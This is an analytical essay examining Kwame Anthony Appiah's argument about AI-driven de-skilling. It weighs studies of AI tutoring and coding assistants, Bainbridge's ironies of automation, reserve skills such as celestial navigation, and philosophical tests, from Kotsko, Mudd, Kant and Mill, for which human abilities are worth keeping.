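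The worst result came from a US university, where access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, October 2026). The three trials differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but teachers directed the use of AI in the clearest success, which suggests that their direction may matter. Appiah had guessed that the Harvard students used their tutor well because they had exams. His caution about generalizing from one trial now looks better founded than his hope that language models could mass-produce the attention of a good tutor.

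The order in which people learn and get help may matter too. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes an MIT experiment in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Signals linked to memory seemed weaker in people who started with ChatGPT and later wrote unaided than in those who did the reverse. The study was small, and its lead researcher, Nataliya Kosmyna, objected to headlines about stupidity and brain rot. There is also evidence that experts can learn from AI. Transformer reports that professional Go players began making better moves, including some that people had not played before, after they saw Google DeepMind's AlphaGo play. These players had already mastered the game and kept playing it themselves.

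Appiah claims that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, have moved from writing code to assessing it. He cites a 2024 study without naming it. As he describes it, the study is about how coders spent their time, and spending more time checking code doesn't make anyone good at checking it. Experienced coders who review Copilot's work today learned to find errors by writing programs and seeing them fail.

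Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects people who are still learning. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill programmers need most if their job is now to find the AI's mistakes. Within the AI group, participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

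## Which abilities does Appiah want kept, and why?

Experiments can show that people are losing a skill, but not whether the skill was worth keeping. To address that question, Appiah sorts losses by why they happen and what people get in return. He doesn't rank the skills themselves, so losing the same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

### The losses he accepts

Some crafts disappeared along with their equipment. Telegraph operators were fluent in dots and dashes, linotype operators were deft at a keyboard that set type in molten metal, and film editors remembered where each scene was on the reels. Other skills were drudgery, such as scrubbing laundry by hand or doing long division on paper. Appiah also mentions a neuroscientist who drafts grant proposals with a language model and isn't bothered that he may get worse at writing them. The neuroscientist regards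 proposals as a performance that funders demand and would rather spend the time on discovery.

Losing a skill can also let more people into an occupation. Scientists who struggle with English can use a chatbot to draft the statements that ethics boards require, and their English has little to do with how good their research is. Appiah's other example is the bakery, with its more varied workforce. In the remaining benign cases, people's effort moves to something better. This may be more abstract work, as with accountants after the spreadsheet, or a new craft, as with cinematographers after the arrival of film. Appiah's younger colleagues insist that working with language models is already becoming such a craft, which includes probing a model and catching its biases and fabrications.

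Losing only the drudgery is harder than this suggests. Adam Kotsko, in *Spare Capacity*, agrees that much hand calculation was meaningless toil, but he thinks the people who feared calculators would weaken our sense of number were right. Someone without that sense won't notice a mistyped figure, and so can't use a calculator responsibly. Grant proposals may be similar. Nobody learns much from writing boilerplate, but a scientist who has to explain why an experiment is worth doing sometimes discovers that it isn't.

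Wider access also has a drawback. Matt Beane, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that when specific roles disappeared, the people whose jobs had centered on those tasks found fewer openings and usually lower pay. Appiah concedes the lower wage at the bakery but doesn't consider the number of jobs.

### Skills for the day the machine fails

In erosive de-skilling, nothing makes up for the loss. Appiah's account draws on "Ironies of Automation," a classic 1983 paper by the industrial psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In Belshaw's summary, automating routine work leaves people with the rare, hard cases and takes away the practice that kept them good enough to handle those cases. Appiah's pilot still needs to know how to fly, but this becomes apparent only when the autopilot fails. Appiah compares people who supervise automated systems to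 a lifeguard who spends most days watching capable swimmers in calm water.

Automation theorists distinguish people in the loop, who take an active part in a machine's decisions, from people on the loop, who only sign off on them afterwards. Appiah worries that lawyers, project managers and analysts who spend months approving a system's drafts will end up on the loop and get out of practice. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) describes similar concerns in a Boston Consulting Group study of 70 senior executives. About 90 percent cited overreliance on AI output without stress-testing or challenging it, and half said they already saw de-skilling in their own companies. These figures reflect the executives' impressions, not tests of employees.

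Appiah doesn't mention that machine failures are harder to notice in an office than in a cockpit. An alarm alerts the pilot when an autopilot disconnects, but a lawyer gets no such signal when a machine drafts a flawed contract, which looks much like a sound one. The lawyer therefore needs the skill for every draft, not only in a rare emergency.

Appiah suggests that workplaces hold regular drills, like a pilot's sessions in a flight simulator, in which people must challenge the machine and show that they can still judge for themselves. This could work fairly well in an office, because an employer could plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Regulators make airlines retrain their pilots, but most offices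 have nobody who would insist on drills, which take up time that the software was supposed to save.

Drills also assume that people had the skill to begin with. Bainbridge noticed that the operators of automated systems were relying on competence from their years of manual work, which the next generation would not have. Vivian Voss thinks this describes an engineer working alongside an AI model even better than it describes the power stations and aircraft Bainbridge had in mind. According to Belshaw, medical educators now distinguish deskilling from "mis-skilling", which is picking up the AI's errors, and "never-skilling", which is failing to build the foundations. Never-skilling is the one problem that drills can't fix. Appiah discusses it when he writes about teaching, but his sorting doesn't include it.

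Only some people need to keep a reserve skill, an ability that is seldom needed but that someone must have when the machine fails. Appiah's example is the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic training in celestial navigation after years of neglect because it worried about the jamming of GPS signals. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but a few who can may be enough to keep a fleet on course if the satellites fail.

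Kotsko thinks a skill survives only through an unbroken chain of teachers with hands-on experience, because written instructions are a poor substitute for them. To reach a high standard, it also needs many practitioners who push one another. Classical music is culturally marginal, but it has enough orchestras, and enough children starting instruments, that Kotsko believes today's best players are the best there have ever been. Ancient Greek and Latin may no longer have enough practitioners. A century ago, most college-educated people had studied at least one of them well enough to stumble through a text. Now even classics majors can graduate without knowing the languages well, and the chain of teachers could break within a generation.

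Celestial navigation passes this test more easily than most skills. The stars are predictable, the methods are in manuals, a calculated position is either right or wrong, and the Academy wanted only basic competence. Reading a scan or assessing a legal argument passes less easily, because medicine and law keep changing, much of the skill isn't written down, and a handful of specialists who rarely handled a real case would struggle to stay good at it. A reserve also helps only if somebody knows when to call on it, and a lawyer who can't see that a contract is flawed won't know to ask for help.

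### Abilities that can't be backups

Appiah worries most about constitutive de-skilling, the loss of judgment, imagination, empathy and "the feel for meaning and proportion." He says these are daily practices, not backups. Skill with a sextant can be a backup because one officer can find the ship's position for everyone aboard. Empathy can't, because nobody can sympathize with a grieving friend on another person's behalf, and a person who used empathy only in emergencies would hardly have it.

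In Appiah's account, people would learn to frame questions in the way that suits the system and to pick from the replies it offers, and they would gradually lose their patience with ambiguity. He doesn't expect spectacular mistakes, and without a moment of failure, this change is hard to test. Among the studies he cites, only the British survey on critical thinking comes close to testing it.

A narrower version of the idea already existed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral de-skilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the philosopher Shannon Vallor with developing the concept. Green expects it to happen as people delegate such decisions to AI, unless they try to prevent it. This version is easier to investigate than Appiah's because it specifies a cause and the kind of decision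 to study.

The word "constitutive" is also ambiguous. Appiah probably means that these abilities are part of a good human life. He surely doesn't mean that imagination literally makes someone human, since an unimaginative person would then be less human than other people. But he needs to explain why empathy is essential to a good life and playing Brahms at the piano isn't, and the essay doesn't do so. His list of abilities also changes. When he names the capacities "in which our humanity resides" in his last paragraph, he keeps judgment and imagination, adds understanding, and omits empathy.

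### How to tell which skills matter

Appiah's essay ends on the skill of knowing which skills matter, but he gives only part of a test for this. A skill is worth keeping if nothing compensates for its loss, if somebody will need it when the system fails, or if it is one of the constitutive capacities. He also warns against deciding out of nostalgia or inertia. He doesn't explain how to tell whether a gain is large enough to compensate for a loss, or whose gain counts. Other writers have proposed fuller tests, and they disagree most clearly about whether students should still write essays.

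carlolc judges a skill by whether people still need it, and by that test even the student essay doesn't have to be kept. carlolc sees the essay as only a way to make thought visible so that someone can test and correct it, and thinks a seminar or an oral exam can do the same. carlolc would protect some early stages of learning, and also emergency skills, because people can need those before they have time to learn them. Anyone who wants to protect more has to show why.

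This test is the clearest one, and it gives the right answer about the telegraph, but it measures only a skill's usefulness. Kotsko objects that the skills people lost to the calculator were human capacities, so people did lose something, though perhaps nothing important. He quotes Simone de Beauvoir, who granted that people can do without Latin, cathedrals and history, but thought that human beings tend to increase their power rather than reduce themselves.

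*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* argues that people should avoid losing the skills that build individual or collective autonomy. These include the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime and the skills that democratic decision-making requires. The paper adds the capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition and making decisions based on values. By this standard, students should still write their first academic essays themselves.

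One argument for this view rests on the value of autonomy, and another on the unhealthiness of depending on AI. A third is that an electromagnetic pulse could knock out electronic equipment, but this argument is weaker than the others because a few people with reserve skills might be enough to cope. The fourth rests on what philosophers call the right to an open future, a young person's claim to reach adulthood with the important choices still open. Kotsko makes a similar point about reading. Many adults choose not to read much, but children who never learn to follow a long text don't get that choice. This would explain why losing the same skill can be worse for a student than for an adult who gives it up.

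The weakest part of Appiah's account is the category of things AI can't simulate, because it makes the importance of moral judgment depend on what machines can't do, which may change. Even if an AI system gave better moral advice than most people, people would still have a reason to make up their own minds, but that reason would be autonomy, which the account already includes.

Sasha Mudd, a philosopher at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, thinks institutions are using the wrong standard. According to SmarterArticles, her paper "Beyond Technocentrism", published in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy in November 2026, criticizes the "output standard", the practice of judging thinking purely by its products. Engineers can reasonably measure a machine's intelligence by how well it achieves goals, but problems start when people treat this as an account of intelligence in general and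 reorganize schools and workplaces around it. An institution first benchmarks an activity such as writing, then comes to describe it in terms of its output, so that an essay becomes a "deliverable." If a machine produces the same thing more cheaply, the human activity looks like waste. Once the institution has switched to the machine, it measures only outputs, which continue to look fine, so it sees no reason to reconsider.

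Mudd's alternative, drawn from Kant's lectures on education, is that people make rational abilities their own only by exercising them. They develop judgment by giving reasons and answering criticism, and doing this repeatedly forms character, including a tolerance for being wrong. The practice is therefore part of what makes learning valuable, and a machine's equally good essay doesn't show that the student could have skipped writing one. In the abstract of *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, a conference paper on the same theme, Mudd warns more sweepingly that machine learning threatens the virtues on which societies depend, because it confuses people about the nature and value of human intelligence.

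Her argument brings out a shift in Appiah's essay. He judges colonoscopy by its output, the number of growths that doctors and software find together, but he judges conversation by what it does to the people talking. Both seem right, because doctors perform colonoscopies for the patient's benefit, whereas an undergraduate paper on *Twelfth Night* benefits only the student who writes it. Mudd objects only to treating output as a sufficient standard, so she could agree about the colonoscopy. Appiah's sorting would be clearer if it separated work that people do for its product from work that they do for its effect on themselves. Some work serves both purposes, such as a junior lawyer's first contracts, which serve a client and train the lawyer.

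Formative value can't be the only test either, because almost any practice forms people somehow. Even scrubbing laundry may teach patience. Kant's readers also disagree about what his ethics implies for AI use. Aylsworth and Castro argue that students who get ChatGPT to write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, a reply to them, instead applies Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means.

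Classifying the technology instead of the skill runs into the same difficulty. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, distinguishes harmful displacement of human cognitive labor from beneficial enhancement and neutral replacement. Guest's examples include the alarm clock compared with the knocker-upper, whose job was to wake people, and the sweatshop compared with the tailor. Applying these categories still requires someone to judge whether a given chatbot is displacing a writer or only replacing a chore.

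### Who decides?

Belshaw defines unlearning as choosing to lose a skill that no longer has any value to you. This fits the neuroscientist and his grant proposals but not the bakery workers, whose employer made the choice. Appiah's "we" includes both the neuroscientist and the workers.

Kotsko points out that teachers decided when children could use calculators, banning them until the children had learned basic arithmetic and rationing them afterwards. This is one reason the old warnings now sound foolish. Nobody made such a decision about smartphones or AI summaries, and he fears that mass literacy may be ending without anyone having voted on it. Private bodies have started to take up the question. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026) is an inquiry into staying human in the age of AI by a council at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank with no authority over schools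 or employers.

Kotsko's chain of teachers is also a reason to question where carlolc puts the burden of proof. A school that keeps teaching a useless skill wastes a few hours a week and can stop at any time, but if it drops a skill it later needs, it may find nobody left to teach it. It would make sense to demand a stronger case from those who want to drop a skill if rebuilding it would be slow, even if it seems to have little use now. This rule also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which skills matter.

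### Appiah's follow-up

Appiah returned to the subject in June 2026 with his essay "AI is changing what we can do. Who we become is still our choice." It is the lead essay in *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of The Humanist Review, a magazine published by Microsoft, which sells AI products. It may be the piece that his curriculum vitae listed as forthcoming in The Futures Review. The essay is about AI's effect on moral character and draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that people's choices shape them.

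Mill set out that idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people exercise judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try legal cases. He thought replacing people with these machines would be a considerable loss, because it matters what sort of people do these things as well as what they do.

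The Atlantic essay gives no reason to count judgment, but not long division, among the constitutive capacities. Mill's argument could supply one, because people use judgment whenever they choose, including when they choose which other skills to keep. On the question of who decides, Mill wanted adults to choose their own way of life. But his argument does not fully support the title of Appiah's follow-up. If choosing takes practice, someone who picks from a chatbot's suggested replies may get very little practice. The workers at the bakery had even less choice, because the company had already bought the machines.
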